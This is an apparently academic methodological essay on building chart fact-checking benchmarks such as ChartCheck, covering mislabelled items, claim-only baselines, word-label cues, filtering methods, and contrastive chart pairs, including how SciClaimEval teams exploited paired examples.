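*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) studied ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using 66 strong classifiers. Judged by a later human relabelling, 11.1% of all the labels were wrong, compared with 61% for the images that every classifier got wrong. Making a benchmark harder by keeping only the items that models fail can therefore fill it with wrong labels. ChartCheck's students avoided this problem by rewriting claims to make them harder. In a benchmark that had kept items models failed, correcting the labels raised the best model's accuracy by about one point, within the margin of error, and moved models in the top ten by up to two places.

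Estimating the overall error rate takes a random sample, because failures are a poor guide to it. Akhtar and colleagues found two wrong labels among 100 random ChartFC entries, which is compatible with a true rate of about 0.2% to 7%. With a sample of 500, an estimate of 3% would have a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. At three minutes a claim and $30 an hour, a postgraduate could review that sample in 25 hours for $750, much less than reviewing the whole test set would cost. The reviewer should not see the existing labels.

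## Testing whether the claim alone gives the label away

A claim can be labelled correctly and still contain a cue, such as "not", that makes the label easy to guess without the chart. Checking claims one at a time cannot reveal this, because each claim is fine on its own. It shows up only when someone counts how often words appear with each label across the whole dataset, or trains a model on the claims without the charts.

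### Early findings in text datasets

Researchers first measured this problem in textual inference, the task of judging how one sentence relates to another. SNLI, the largest early dataset for this task, consists of true, possibly true and false sentences that crowd workers wrote about photo captions. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It chose the correct label out of three for 67% of the test sentences, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset that covers several genres of text, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for the most common label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports the same kind of experiment on ten datasets,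 and the model clearly beat always choosing the most common label on six of them.

The classifier could predict the label from the sentence alone because workers wrote each kind of sentence in predictable ways. To make a sentence false, they often used "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", or said that the people in the photo were sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The word "cat" was also more common in false sentences, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. True sentences tended to use general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". Sentences that might be true were longer because workers added a reason or a purpose, and they made up half of all sentences with at least twelve tokens (words and punctuation marks).

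Some of these habits seem to come from the instructions. SNLI's worked example used a caption about two dogs running through a field. The true sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and the sentence that might be true included a purpose, "to catch a stick". ChartCheck's instructions also had worked examples, so it would be worth checking whether the claims repeat their wording unusually often.

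The best-known case in fact-checking is FEVER. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained the language model BERT on FEVER's claims without any evidence. It got 61.7% of the labels right, against a majority baseline of 33.3%, and was only about eight points behind the leading system that used the evidence. They also listed the two-word phrases most closely tied to refuted claims.

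| Phrase | Refuted, training data | Refuted, development data |
|---|---|---|
| did not | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | 90% | 96% |
| refused to | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | 88% | 96% |
| only ever | 86% | 82% |
| unable to | 88% | 95% |

These shares are very high for a dataset in which only about a fifth of the training claims are refuted. Most of the phrases would not have triggered the highlight for "not" on the annotation screen. Annotators may have avoided "not" by negating the sentence another way, which left a cue that was just as easy to learn.

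### Counting cue words

Two measures describe how useful a cue is. Productivity is the share of claims containing the cue that have the most common label among those claims. Coverage is the share of all claims that contain the cue. Niven and Kao (2019) introduced both in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* for a task in which a model chooses between two sentences. Ullrich, Drchal and colleagues (2022), who built Czech fact-checking data, applied them to single claims.

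Take a dataset of 10,000 claims, half supported and half refuted, in which "not" occurs in 600 refuted claims and 200 supported ones. Its productivity is 600/800, or 0.75, and its coverage is 800/10,000, or 0.08. Now consider a rule that answers "refutes" whenever a claim contains "not" and "supports" otherwise. It gets 600 of the 800 claims with the word right, and 4,800 of the 9,200 claims without it, which makes 54% overall. With two equally common labels, the accuracy of such a rule is

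accuracy = 0.5 + coverage × (2 × productivity − 1)

A four-point gain from one word can matter because a model can learn many cues at once. If five words like this one pointed to "refutes", five equally predictive words pointed to "supports", and no claim contained more than one of the ten, a model that used all ten would score 70%.

In the same example, filtering only the refuted claims creates a new cue. If the filter removes the 600 refuted claims with "not" and the workers replace them with 600 other refuted claims, "not" occurs only in the 200 supported claims, so its productivity rises to 1. Its coverage falls to 0.02 and the rule, now reversed, reaches only 52% accuracy, but every claim that contains the word can be labelled correctly from the word alone. If nobody replaces the 600 claims, the labels also become unbalanced, with 53.2% of the remaining 9,400 claims supported. Gururangan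 and colleagues gave the same warning about deleting false sentences that contain "no".

Unbalanced labels distort productivity. In FEVER's training data 55% of the claims are supported, so a word with no connection to the label would have a productivity of about 0.55. Ullrich and colleagues dealt with this by drawing ten random subsets with balanced labels and averaging the results. For a single ranking, they combined productivity and coverage in a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either value is low. That choice has an odd result. In the Czech translation of FEVER, the top word is "je" ("is"), with a productivity of 0.34 when three balanced labels would give 0.33 by chance. "Není" ("is not") comes 21st, although 91% of the claims containing it are refuted, because it occurs in only 2% of claims. (Their text gives its productivity as 0.57, but the 0.91 in their table fits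 the other negations listed there.)

Local mutual information, which Schuster and colleagues used for their list of phrases, handles common but uninformative words better. For a word w and a label l it is

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log(p(l | w) / p(l))

Here p(w, l) is the share of claims that contain the word and carry the label, p(l | w) is the share of the word's claims that carry the label, and p(l) is the label's share of all claims. When a word has no connection to the label, the last two are equal and the score is zero. For "not" and "refutes" in the example, it is 0.06 × log(0.75/0.5), or about 0.024. A word such as "merely" that occurs in ten claims, all refuted, has perfect productivity but scores only 0.001 × log(1/0.5), or about 0.0007. (Schuster and colleagues divide by the number of phrases in the data rather than the number of claims, which makes all the scores smaller but hardly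 affects the ranking.)

Rare words also produce false alarms. A word that occurs in 20 claims has a 4% chance of splitting at least 15 to 5 in favour of one label by luck. A dataset with a thousand such words would contain about 40 apparent cues with a productivity of 0.75 or more. The 600 to 200 split for "not" could hardly be luck, because it is about 14 standard deviations from an even split. So it makes sense to set a minimum count, and to check that a cue found in the training claims also holds in the validation claims, as Schuster and colleagues did.

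Word counts reveal only the patterns that someone thinks to check. Sentence length helped predict the label in SNLI, and chart claims may have their own patterns. For example, workers can copy "36%" from the chart when writing a true claim, but may well choose a round figure such as "half" when inventing a false one. Counting "not" wouldn't reveal this difference, but a model trained on the claims alone might detect it.

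### Training a claim-only baseline

A claim-only baseline uses the dataset's own training, validation and test sets but gives the model only the claim. For ChartCheck this means leaving out the chart, the caption and also the explanation, which often states the answer. The researcher fine-tunes a pretrained text model on the training claims and labels, uses the validation claims to decide when to stop, and then scores it on the test claims.

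The claim-only test works best with the same text model as the full system, so that the two scores differ only because of the evidence. It also needs several runs with different random seeds. Niven and Kao had 1,210 training examples, and five of their 20 BERT runs learned almost nothing, so anyone who ran the experiment only once could have concluded, one time in four, that there was nothing to find.

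A claim-only model's score means little without comparing it with the majority baseline. Always answering "supports" scores 51.6% on ChartCheck's 1,920 test claims, and a score on that many claims can easily be off by two points by chance. A claim-only model would therefore need to score about 54% for us to be confident that it had found a cue.

| Dataset | Labels | Majority baseline | Claim-only model | Difference |
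|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3 | 34.3% | 67.0% | +32.7 |
| MultiNLI (first test set) | 3 | 35.4% | 53.9% | +18.5 |
| FEVER | 3 | 33.3% | 61.7% | +28.4 |
| SciFact | 3 | 41.3% | 44.5% | +3.2 |
| FEVEROUS | 3 | 56% | 58% | +2 |
| ChartFC | 2 | 55.6% | 52% | −3.6 |

On FEVER, the claim-only model achieved more than three quarters of the leading system's gain over the majority baseline. On SciFact, it achieved less than a tenth of the gain that the same model made with the evidence, when it scored 75.7%. SciFact's figures also come from only 300 claims, so the claim-only model's 3.2-point lead over the baseline could be luck.

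FEVEROUS is a successor to FEVER with 87,026 claims, whose evidence includes tables as well as text. Its builders measured the association between words and labels during annotation, when they could still change the instructions. That is probably the easiest time to look for cues. We can't tell from the table how much the monitoring contributed, because the annotators were also a different group with more training.

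A claim-only model scored 52% on ChartFC. Akhtar and colleagues compare this with the 63.8% of their best model and conclude that the claims are not enough to classify correctly. The 52% is slightly better than a coin toss but worse than always answering "supports", which would have scored 55.6% because 885 of the 1,591 test claims are supported. The result shows no sign of a useful cue in the claims, and the model may have learned regularities in the training claims that did not hold in the test claims.

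Some of ChartFC's other scores are at or near the majority baseline. PReFIL, a model built for answering questions about charts, scored 55.6%, exactly what it would get by answering "supports" every time. Without the text extracted from the charts, the best combination of a text model and an image model scored 60.1%, less than five points above the baseline.

In *Encoded but Not Routed*, Kumar, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal states of three open models as the models processed claims about charts in scientific papers. The scores are the chance that a classifier ranks a random supported claim above a random refuted one, so guessing gives 50%. The best classifiers reached 58–67% with the claim alone and 84–89% with the chart as well. The wording probably reveals something about the label, but there were only 162 different claims, and the researchers chose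 the best layer of each model using the test data, which inflates all of these figures.

### What a low score leaves open

A claim-only model can score low because it is too weak, even when the claims contain cues to the label. On SNLI, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports 64% for a classifier that counts single words and 72% for BERT. On FEVER, InferSent, an older model, reached 57.3%, about four points less than BERT. In both cases, a researcher who tried only the weaker model would have underestimated the cues. A small training set, like SciFact's, also leads to underestimates.

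Patterns that appear only when a model sees the whole input are a harder problem. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows, with synthetic and real data, that a dataset can have trivial patterns of this kind. In one group of SNLI examples, the sentence to be checked against a caption says that a child is crying, and the label is contradiction when the caption contains the word "camera". A model can learn this combination without knowing that children tend to smile for photographs.

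A chart dataset could have the same flaw. Suppose workers habitually use "rose" in true claims about line charts and false claims about bar charts, and use "fell" the other way round. If the four combinations are equally common, each word and each chart type appears equally often with supported and refuted claims. A claim-only model then scores 50%, and so does a model that sees only the charts. A model that sees both can score 100% from the chart type and one word, without reading any values from the chart.

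Such a perfect pattern is unlikely, but a weaker version could easily go unnoticed. One way to look for it is to give the model the claim and a few crude facts about the chart, such as its type and number of bars, and see whether the score rises. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of ways to find weaknesses in inference data, likewise concludes that data can still contain cues when a model scores near chance on part of the input.

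### What a high score leaves open

When a claim-only model does well, the claims contain a cue to the label. A model that also sees the evidence could still be using the evidence rather than that cue.

Gururangan and colleagues split the test sentences into "easy" ones, which their text classifier labelled correctly without the caption, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. Three leading inference models scored 92–93% on the easy SNLI sentences and 69–73% on the hard ones. The researchers took this gap as evidence that the models relied heavily on the artefacts. The gap does suggest that the wording helped, but the classifier got every hard sentence wrong by definition, so models that got about 70% of them right must also have used the captions a good deal.

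Niven and Kao's case is clearer. Their task gives a model a claim, a reason and two sentences that might link them, only one of which fits. BERT's best run got 77% right, three points below people with no training in the task. When the model saw only the two candidate sentences, its best run still got 71%. Niven and Kao explain the remaining six points by adding up the gains from two more partial inputs, but this is loose reasoning because each comparison uses the best of 20 runs. The averages are better evidence for their point, at 67.1% with the full input and 65.6% without the claim and reason. When they added mirrored versions of the examples, so that the cues no longer favoured either answer, the best run fell to 53%. FEVER's leading system also dropped, from 81.8% to 58.7%, on pairs that Schuster and colleagues had rewritten to cancel the cues.

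Testing whether a model uses a cue usually means changing part of the input and checking whether the answer changes. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) credits Srikanth and Rudinger with raising this question for inference models in 2022 and proposing to test it with edited examples, called counterfactuals. For a chart benchmark, the researcher can keep the claim "Hydro is the primary source of energy for electricity production in Romania" and redraw the pie with the shares of hydro and gas swapped, so that the right answer becomes "refutes". A model that still answers "supports" either ignored the chart or misread it, and asking it to read out the two shares would help show which.

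Other tests leave the evidence unchanged. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of models that judge where an AI agent's work went wrong, describes moving a cue while leaving the error in place, so that any change in the answer comes from the cue. It also mentions testing models on examples by annotators who wrote none of the training data. ChartCheck's test sets contain new claims, but if the same workers wrote claims for all the sets, their habits appear in both the training and test data. A project that records who wrote each claim could reserve some writers' claims for testing.

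The same study points out that comparing two overall scores hides how the models' answers differ. If a full model scores 74% and a claim-only model 60%, the net gain is 14 points. The full model might get everything right that the claim-only model does, plus another 14% of the claims. Or it might correct 30% of the claims and get 16% wrong that the claim-only model had right. In the second case it is clearly doing something other than following the wording. Reporting the percentages corrected and newly wrong takes no extra experiments.

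Researchers also disagree about which word correlations count as faults. Gardner and colleagues argued in 2021 that in complex language tasks every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, because the word's effect should depend on its context. Eisenstein replied in 2022 that almost any word will correlate with the label to some extent, so deciding which correlations would mislead a model takes knowledge of the subject. Gururangan and colleagues had already noticed a difficult case, the word "animal", which often marks a true sentence because a dog really is an animal. Deleting those examples would also remove something worth learning.

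For charts the strict view seems about right, since the same sentence can be true of one chart and false of another. A few claims are exceptions, such as "Gas and hydro together supplied 130% of the electricity", which is false whatever the pie chart looks like. That claim may be a worthwhile test of arithmetic and common sense, but it doesn't test chart reading and would be better left out.

### Models that have not trained on the dataset

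All the claim-only results above come from models trained on the dataset's own claims. Researchers now usually test a large model zero-shot, with instructions but no training on the dataset. Such a model could have learned that ChartCheck's workers favour a certain phrase only if its original training material included the data, which is possible because the data are public.

Claims written by language models may give their labels away even to a model that wasn't trained on them. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* reports that classifiers trained on one language model's sentences did much better on other language models' sentences than on human ones, which suggests that the models share writing habits. GPT-4o wrote the false claims in ClimateViz, so a related model might find them easier to recognise if it produces the same cues in its own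 writing.

The more common way to answer without the chart is to use outside knowledge. One ChartCheck claim is that Andrés Manuel López Obrador's share of the vote in the 2006 Mexican election fell as officials counted more polling stations. Newspapers covered that count in detail, so a model may answer from memory. Many of ChartCheck's charts probably also appear in Wikipedia articles that language models have trained on.

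Answering from memory is a fault even when the answer is right, because the evidence can change. Schuster and colleagues give the example "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until the tennis player Simona Halep won in July 2019. A model with older knowledge would label it true regardless of the current evidence. A model that had learned from FEVER to associate "failed to" with false claims would have labelled it false even when it was true.

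Schuster and colleagues tried to measure the effect of prior knowledge by training InferSent twice, once starting with word representations learned from a large body of text, which contain some information about the world, and once with random ones. The two versions scored 57.3% and 54.1%, so most of the result did not depend on prior knowledge. But word representations contain far less knowledge than a modern language model, so the experiment can't show how often a model like GPT-4V could answer from memory.

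A model can also favour one answer. Lal and colleagues found this in most of the twelve models they tested on MuSciClaims, whose 1,515 items are divided equally between "support", "contradict" and "neutral". GPT-4o recognised 93% of the supported claims but only 23% of the contradicted ones. Given an original claim and its altered version, it changed its answer in at most 30% of cases, depending on what the annotators had altered. OpenAI's o3, one of the two best models, was more balanced, recognising 74% of the supported claims and 61% of the contradicted ones.

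A bias towards "supports" adds little to a score on balanced data, but on a benchmark made up mostly of supported claims it would raise the score and could be mistaken for skill. Reports should therefore give accuracy separately for each label. These models also called too few claims refuted, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had learned to associate "not" with refuted claims, the usual worry about cues.

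Lal and colleagues also removed the figure or the caption from the 918 biology items, out of 1,515 items in total. The table gives the models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged over the three labels. Random guessing would score about 0.33.

| Model | Figure and caption | Caption only | Figure only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
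| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| InternVL3 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Without the figure, InternVL3 kept about three quarters of its lead over guessing, and GPT-4o mini did slightly better than with it. Lal and colleagues conclude that the models don't combine the two sources well. Another explanation is that captions of scientific figures contain a lot of information. For the neutral items, the researchers paired a claim with an unrelated figure from the same paper, and the caption alone may reveal the mismatch. Because the models still saw the caption, this is not a claim-only test, and it can't separate the effect of the caption from that of the claim's wording or of prior knowledge.

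Kumar and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, when the models were given the chart. In the last layer of two Qwen models, the image received only 4–11% of the attention that its share of the input would predict. A third model, InternVL3-8B, gave the image close to its proportional share in most layers but still answered only 56.2% of the claims about basic bar charts correctly. A simple classifier using the same model's internal states got 82.7%, so information about the chart was present but had little influence on the answer. Asking the models to describe the chart first raised InternVL3-8B's F1 by 4.6 points but lowered it for both Qwen models, in one case by 13.5 points. Kumar and colleagues note that these results are correlational, and they come from fairly small open models.

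For a benchmark like ChartCheck, the most useful zero-shot test is to run the same prompt with the chart and caption, without them, and with those of a different chart. The model must choose an answer each time, and the researcher counts refusals separately. A score near 51.6% without the chart would mean that neither wording nor knowledge helps much. If the score is well above that, replacing "Romania" with "Country A" and "hydro" with "Source B" would show how much of it depends on knowing the facts, since those changes leave words like "not" in place. The mismatched chart tests whether the model notices that the evidence is unrelated to the claim.

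### ChartCheck's scores

The main results for ChartCheck by Akhtar and colleagues include no model given only the claim, which makes the scores of the fine-tuned systems hard to interpret. The best system, which uses the text model DeBERTa, averaged 73.8% over the two test sets, 22 points above the majority baseline. If DeBERTa scored 60% on the claims alone, more than a third of that gain could come from the wording, but almost none could if it scored 52%. Running this baseline would take little time, because the data are public and the model is small.

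Some indirect evidence suggests that the cues in the wording are weak. A fine-tuned model that can't read a chart has only the claim's wording to go on, so strong cues should keep its accuracy well above 50%. After fine-tuning, MatCha, a model that works directly on the chart image, got only 39% of 39 claims about 3D pie charts right, which would be very unlikely if the wording alone gave 65% accuracy. This is a hint at most, because a model that misreads a chart may do worse than one that ignores it.

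The charts in ChartCheck's first test set also occur in the training set, with about five training claims per chart, so a claim-only model could also use facts learned in training to label the test claims. For example, a model trained on the supported claim "Hydro is the primary source" might reject a test claim that coal produces more electricity than hydro in Romania, even without the pie chart. A claim-only model should therefore be scored separately on each test set. A higher score on the first would suggest that the model has memorised facts about the charts, while its score on the second would reflect wording and general knowledge.

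The published scores give little sign that the models memorised the charts. Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned ten systems, of which five scored higher on the first test set and five on the second. The models may have difficulty memorising charts, or the memorised facts may rarely be enough to judge the new claims.

Zero-shot scores don't have this problem. *Are Large Vision Language Models up to the Challenge of Chart Comprehension* (Islam, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reports four.

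| Model | F1, first test set | F1, second test set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 73.5 | 71.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71.7 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 71.4 | 68.1 |
| Phi-3 Vision | 70.8 | 70.9 |

GPT-4V's scores are identical to those Akhtar and colleagues reported, so they may not be a separate measurement. The models' scores are close together, even though Phi-3 is a small open model. Claude 3 Haiku did better on the second test set, which weakens the case that the claims in that set are harder.

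These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the 73.8% that was once the best result on ChartCheck can't indicate how a current model would do. A newer model would also need its own test without the chart, because a model with more world knowledge can answer more of the claims from memory.

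## Removing the cues

Cues are easiest to remove while workers are still writing, because a worker can reword a claim in seconds. After collection, the builders have to delete claims they have already paid for. A third method is to pair each claim with two charts, one that supports it and one that refutes it, so that no word in the claim can predict the label. This method costs the most per claim and gives the best protection. But in a recent competition that used it, teams found a new way to score well without judging each piece of evidence on its own.

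### While workers write

FEVER's screen highlighted "not", and its annotators apparently turned to phrases such as "failed to" instead. A form that counts words and phrases as claims arrive can catch these substitutes too. When a worker types "failed to" in a false claim, the form can show how many earlier claims with that phrase were false and suggest using it in a true claim.

*Real-Time Visual Feedback to Guide Benchmark Creation* (Arunkumar, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of this kind, VAIDA, and tests it on the sentence-writing task used to create SNLI. VAIDA scores each sentence on seven features, including its overlap with earlier sentences and how often its words occur under each label, and shows a red, yellow or green signal for each feature. The worker can revise the sentence or press a button that replaces the word that most influences a model's answer. In a user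 study, the level of artefacts fell by 45.8% and workers' reported workload by 31.1%.

The 45.8% may overstate the improvement, because the score that guided the workers also seems to be the one used to measure it. More independent evidence comes from existing models, which did worse on the new sentences. BERT's performance fell by 31.3% and that of GPT-3, a much larger model, by 15%. Harder sentences could still contain cues of their own. The scores also need something to compare with, and they stabilized only after about 50 sentences.

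Another approach is to have workers write for a model that answers immediately, and reward them when it is wrong. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned workers to write questions with or without a model to fool. Models trained on the questions written to fool a model usually did better on other datasets collected that way, but worse on a varied collection of datasets from other domains. Models therefore seem to learn something narrower from these questions than from ordinary ones. Arunkumar and colleagues also warn that the method can introduce new artefacts and that its results depend on the model used.

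The effect of asking workers to fool a model probably depends on what the model sees. If it reads the chart, workers will look for charts it misreads, such as 3D pies, and the dataset will fill up with examples of that model's weaknesses. If it sees only the claim, workers can fool it only by avoiding the usual wording for a label or by using that wording under the other label. For example, a model that associates "not" with refuted claims would mislabel the supported claim "Gas did not supply half of the electricity". The builders would have to retrain the model often, or workers would write so many claims like this that "not" became a sign of a supported claim. The claim-only version would need a pilot, since we can't infer from Kaushik and colleagues' result how it would work.

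The opponent can also be a person. In *Fool Me Twice* (Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021), Google employees played a game in which they wrote true or false claims about Wikipedia pages. Another player then saw two claims and had to spot the false one. That player started with 120 points and lost some with every second and every piece of evidence requested, and these went to the claim's writer. Neither player earned anything from a wrong guess, so writers gained nothing by making claims impossible.

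The game produced 12,968 claims, 49.4% of them true. The researchers looked for claims that players consistently solved without evidence and found none. In FEVER, the word pairs most closely tied to refuted claims include "is only" and "did not", whereas in this dataset they are mostly ordinary ones such as "the second" and "was a". A chart project could copy the game almost unchanged, since its workers already write a true and a false claim for each chart. Players would see both claims with the chart hidden and give up points to uncover it. It would be hard to find enough keen players, and paid workers might click through the game like any other task.

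### Deleting claims that a model can guess

The simplest way to remove cues after collection is to train a claim-only model and delete every claim it labels correctly, but this deletes far too many claims. With two balanced labels, even a model that has learned nothing is right half the time. If a claim-only model scored 60% on ChartCheck's 7,607 training claims, only about 3,000 would remain.

It can also reverse a cue, as filtering only the refuted claims does. In the earlier example of 10,000 claims, 600 refuted claims and 200 supported ones contain "not". Only the 200 supported ones would remain, so "not" would then predict that a claim is supported.

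More careful filters delete a little at a time. AFLite, which Arunkumar and colleagues used to sort good examples from bad, is the best known. Applied to claims alone, such a filter works roughly like this:

1. Split the claims at random into a training part and a held-out part.
2. Train a simple classifier on the training part and have it label the held-out claims.
3. Repeat this with many random splits, and record how often the classifiers get each claim right when it is held out.
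4. Delete a small batch of the most predictable claims, if they are above a set cutoff.
5. Start again with the remaining claims, and stop when few or none exceed the cutoff.

Deleting claims in small batches should keep the filter from reversing the cue. As refuted claims with "not" are deleted, the classifiers rely on the word less, and once about 200 refuted and 200 supported claims with "not" are left, the word no longer predicts the label. Reaching that point takes 400 deletions. To keep the labels balanced, the builders would also have to delete 400 supported claims without "not", so removing this one cue would shrink the dataset by 8%.

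Filtering deletes many easy but valid claims. For example, "Visitor numbers did not recover at all after 2020" is false for the museum chart, and a reader has to compare three bars to find out. A claim-only model may guess the label from "not", but the claim still tests chart reading in any model that doesn't use that shortcut. Deleting such claims leaves the benchmark with more unusual phrasing than people normally use.

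This kind of deletion also concentrates wrong labels, as does any method that keeps the items models get wrong, though a gradual filter would do less damage. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, call it "model specific", because a filter finds only the patterns its own classifier can learn.

Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a one-step filter to build *M2-Verify*, a benchmark of 469,264 claims about figures in scientific papers, 15,953 of them medical. A language model extracted the supported claims from the papers. Medical captions often describe the figure in detail, so the researchers discarded any claim that the model could verify from the caption alone. They don't report how many claims this removed. A model then altered supported claims to produce the refuted ones.

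They later tested three systems with and without the figure. The table gives micro-F1, which here is in effect the percentage of correct answers.

| System | Medical, with figure | Medical, without | General science, with figure | General science, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.3 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.5 | 56.5 | 65.0 | 46.6 |
| MOCHEG | 76.3 | 74.6 | 60.5 | 60.8 |

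Two of the three did almost as well on the medical claims without seeing the figure, even though medical captions were the reason for the filter. This may be because the filter came before the step that produced the refuted claims, so nothing removed refuted claims that could be identified from the caption or their own wording. MOCHEG, a fact-checking system trained on the dataset, could have learned such wording. Qwen2.5-VL had no such training, so it must have relied on the captions, general knowledge or a preference for one label. Filtering claims with both labels at the end of the process would have been safer.

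### The same claim under both labels

Builders can add evidence that reverses the label instead of deleting claims. Schuster and colleagues did this for part of FEVER in 2019. They started with 239 pairs of claim and evidence that the leading system, NSMN, had labelled correctly, and wrote a second claim and a second evidence sentence for each. One original claim is "Tim Roth is an English actor", with a Wikipedia sentence that supports it. In the new claim and the new sentence, Roth is American. Each sentence supports its own claim and refutes the other claim, which gives two supported pairs and two refuted pairs.

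The full symmetric test set has 956 pairs. Every claim and every evidence sentence appears once under each label, so a model can't predict the label from either one alone. Two people checked 285 of the pairs and agreed with the labels 94% of the time. Three models trained on FEVER did much worse on the new pairs than on ordinary FEVER claims.

| Model | FEVER | New pairs | FEVER, re-weighted training | New pairs, re-weighted training |
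|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% | – | – |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% | 76.0% | 59.3% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% | 84.6% | 61.6% |

NSMN's 58.7% on the new pairs is close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin, but well above the 33% that a system looking only at the claim would score. Schuster and colleagues chose original pairs that NSMN had got right. A claim-only system would therefore get the original claim wrong when it reappeared with the new evidence, and would get the new claim right in one of its two appearances. NSMN's higher score means that it used the evidence a fair amount, though much less than its FEVER score suggests.

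The last two columns show the effect of changing the training instead of the test. Schuster and colleagues gave extra weight to training claims whose label went against the usual pattern. In the example with "not", this could mean counting each of the 200 supported claims three times to balance the 600 refuted ones. In the weighted FEVER data, the share of claims with "did not" that were refuted fell from 83% to 35%, close to the third expected if the three labels were equally common. The two retrained models gained about three points on the new pairs. Another group of methods first trains a claim-only model, then has the main model learn less from the examples that the claim-only model labels easily.

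These methods can improve a model, but the test claims keep their cues. When they relied less on cues, BERT lost 1.6 points on ordinary FEVER claims and ESIM lost 4.8. A team that discounts the cues will therefore tend to rank below one that exploits them on a test that contains them. Benchmark builders also can't control how others train their models.

Schuster and colleagues wrote their contrasting evidence by hand, which is slow. *Get Your Vitamin C!* instead draws it from Wikipedia's edit history to build the VitaminC dataset. The researchers collected about 200 million revisions and used a classifier to pick out roughly 305,000 edited sentences that looked like factual changes. Annotators confirmed 107,056 of these. Where possible, 70 writers produced two claims for each edit. For an edit that updated Toyota's Prius sales from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, one claim put sales below five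 million and the other put them above. Each version of the sentence supports one claim and refutes the other.

The round figure limits word overlap between the claim and its evidence. If writers copied "4.7 million" from the sentence, claims would share more words with evidence that supports them than with evidence that refutes them, and a model could learn to predict the label by counting shared words. Chart claims that copy a printed "36%" carry the same risk.

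The edits yielded 325,724 pairs of claim and evidence, and a version of the symmetric method added another 163,180. When the researchers replaced the evidence with a contrasting version, a model trained only on FEVER changed its verdict in 56% of cases. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised that share to 86%, while accuracy on FEVER fell only from 95.1% to 94.2%. Unlike re-weighting, the extra data brought a large improvement with little loss of accuracy on the original task.

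### One claim and two charts

Swapping two labels in the legend is a simple way to get contrasting evidence for a chart benchmark. In the pie chart of Romanian electricity, swapping hydro and gas gives hydro the 10% slice and gas the 36% slice. The table shows how this swap affects four claims.

| Claim | Original chart | Edited chart |
|---|---|---|
| Hydro is the primary source of electricity | Supports | Refutes |
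| Gas supplied more than three times as much as hydro | Refutes | Supports |
| Half of the electricity came from gas | Refutes | Refutes |
| Hydro and gas together supplied less than half | Supports | Supports |

The first two claims make usable pairs. The third needs a different edit, such as enlarging the gas slice to 50%, and the fourth changes only if the two shares add up to a different total. So someone has to check each claim against each edited chart.

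Making a separate edited chart for each of the 981 claims in ChartCheck's second test set would cost about $4,900 at ten minutes per edit and $30 an hour, plus verification. The cost would be lower if some charts were reused, since one edited chart can often serve several claims. The edited pie chart still lists the Romanian regulator as its source, so the dataset's documentation should state that the altered charts are fictional.

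Ho and colleagues used this design for SciClaimEval, which has tables and figures from 180 papers in natural language processing, machine learning and medicine. Eleven graduate students and researchers did the annotation and received a funded trip instead of pay. They took sentences that refer to a particular table or figure, set aside those that depend on subjective terms such as "large margin", and kept those that the evidence clearly supported. They then edited the evidence until it no longer supported the claim. In tables they mostly changed cell values. In figures they most often swapped legend labels, but they also flipped graphs, exchanged category labels, changed the heights of bars and added false data points.

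*Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu et al., 2026) describes the current version, which has 1,633 examples, slightly fewer than the first release. Of these, 863 are supported and 770 are refuted, while 987 use tables and 646 use figures. The main measure is pair accuracy, which counts a claim as correct only if a system labels both versions of the evidence correctly, so guessing gives 25%.

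### How the pairs became a shortcut

Fourteen teams submitted 177 runs to the SciClaimEval task at NTCIR, a series of evaluation campaigns in which teams run their systems on the same data. In the main part, systems decided whether one piece of evidence supported a claim. Two teams reached a pair accuracy of 98.1% on the test set, but the six top-ranked systems all used the fact that each claim came with two versions of its evidence. The best system that judged every example alone reached 73.8%. On the development set, the two leading teams reported that their pair accuracy fell from 95.7% to 74.4% and from 94.3% to 82.7% without the pair information.

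Pairing helps because comparing two charts is easier than judging each one separately. Suppose a model gives the original chart a support score of 0.9 and the edited copy 0.7. Judging them separately, it accepts both and gets the edited one wrong. If it can use the fact that exactly one chart supports the claim, it picks the higher score and gets both right, although it has still misread the edited chart. People checking claims in practice don't have a second, altered chart to compare with.

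The organisers had withheld the field that links paired examples in the test data, but the pairs could still be matched because both examples contain the same claim, word for word. In *SciTrue*, one of the two leading entries, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) grouped the development examples by claim text and recovered all 352 pairs. Their combination of three models got 253 pairs right without comparing the two versions, and comparing them corrected another 80.

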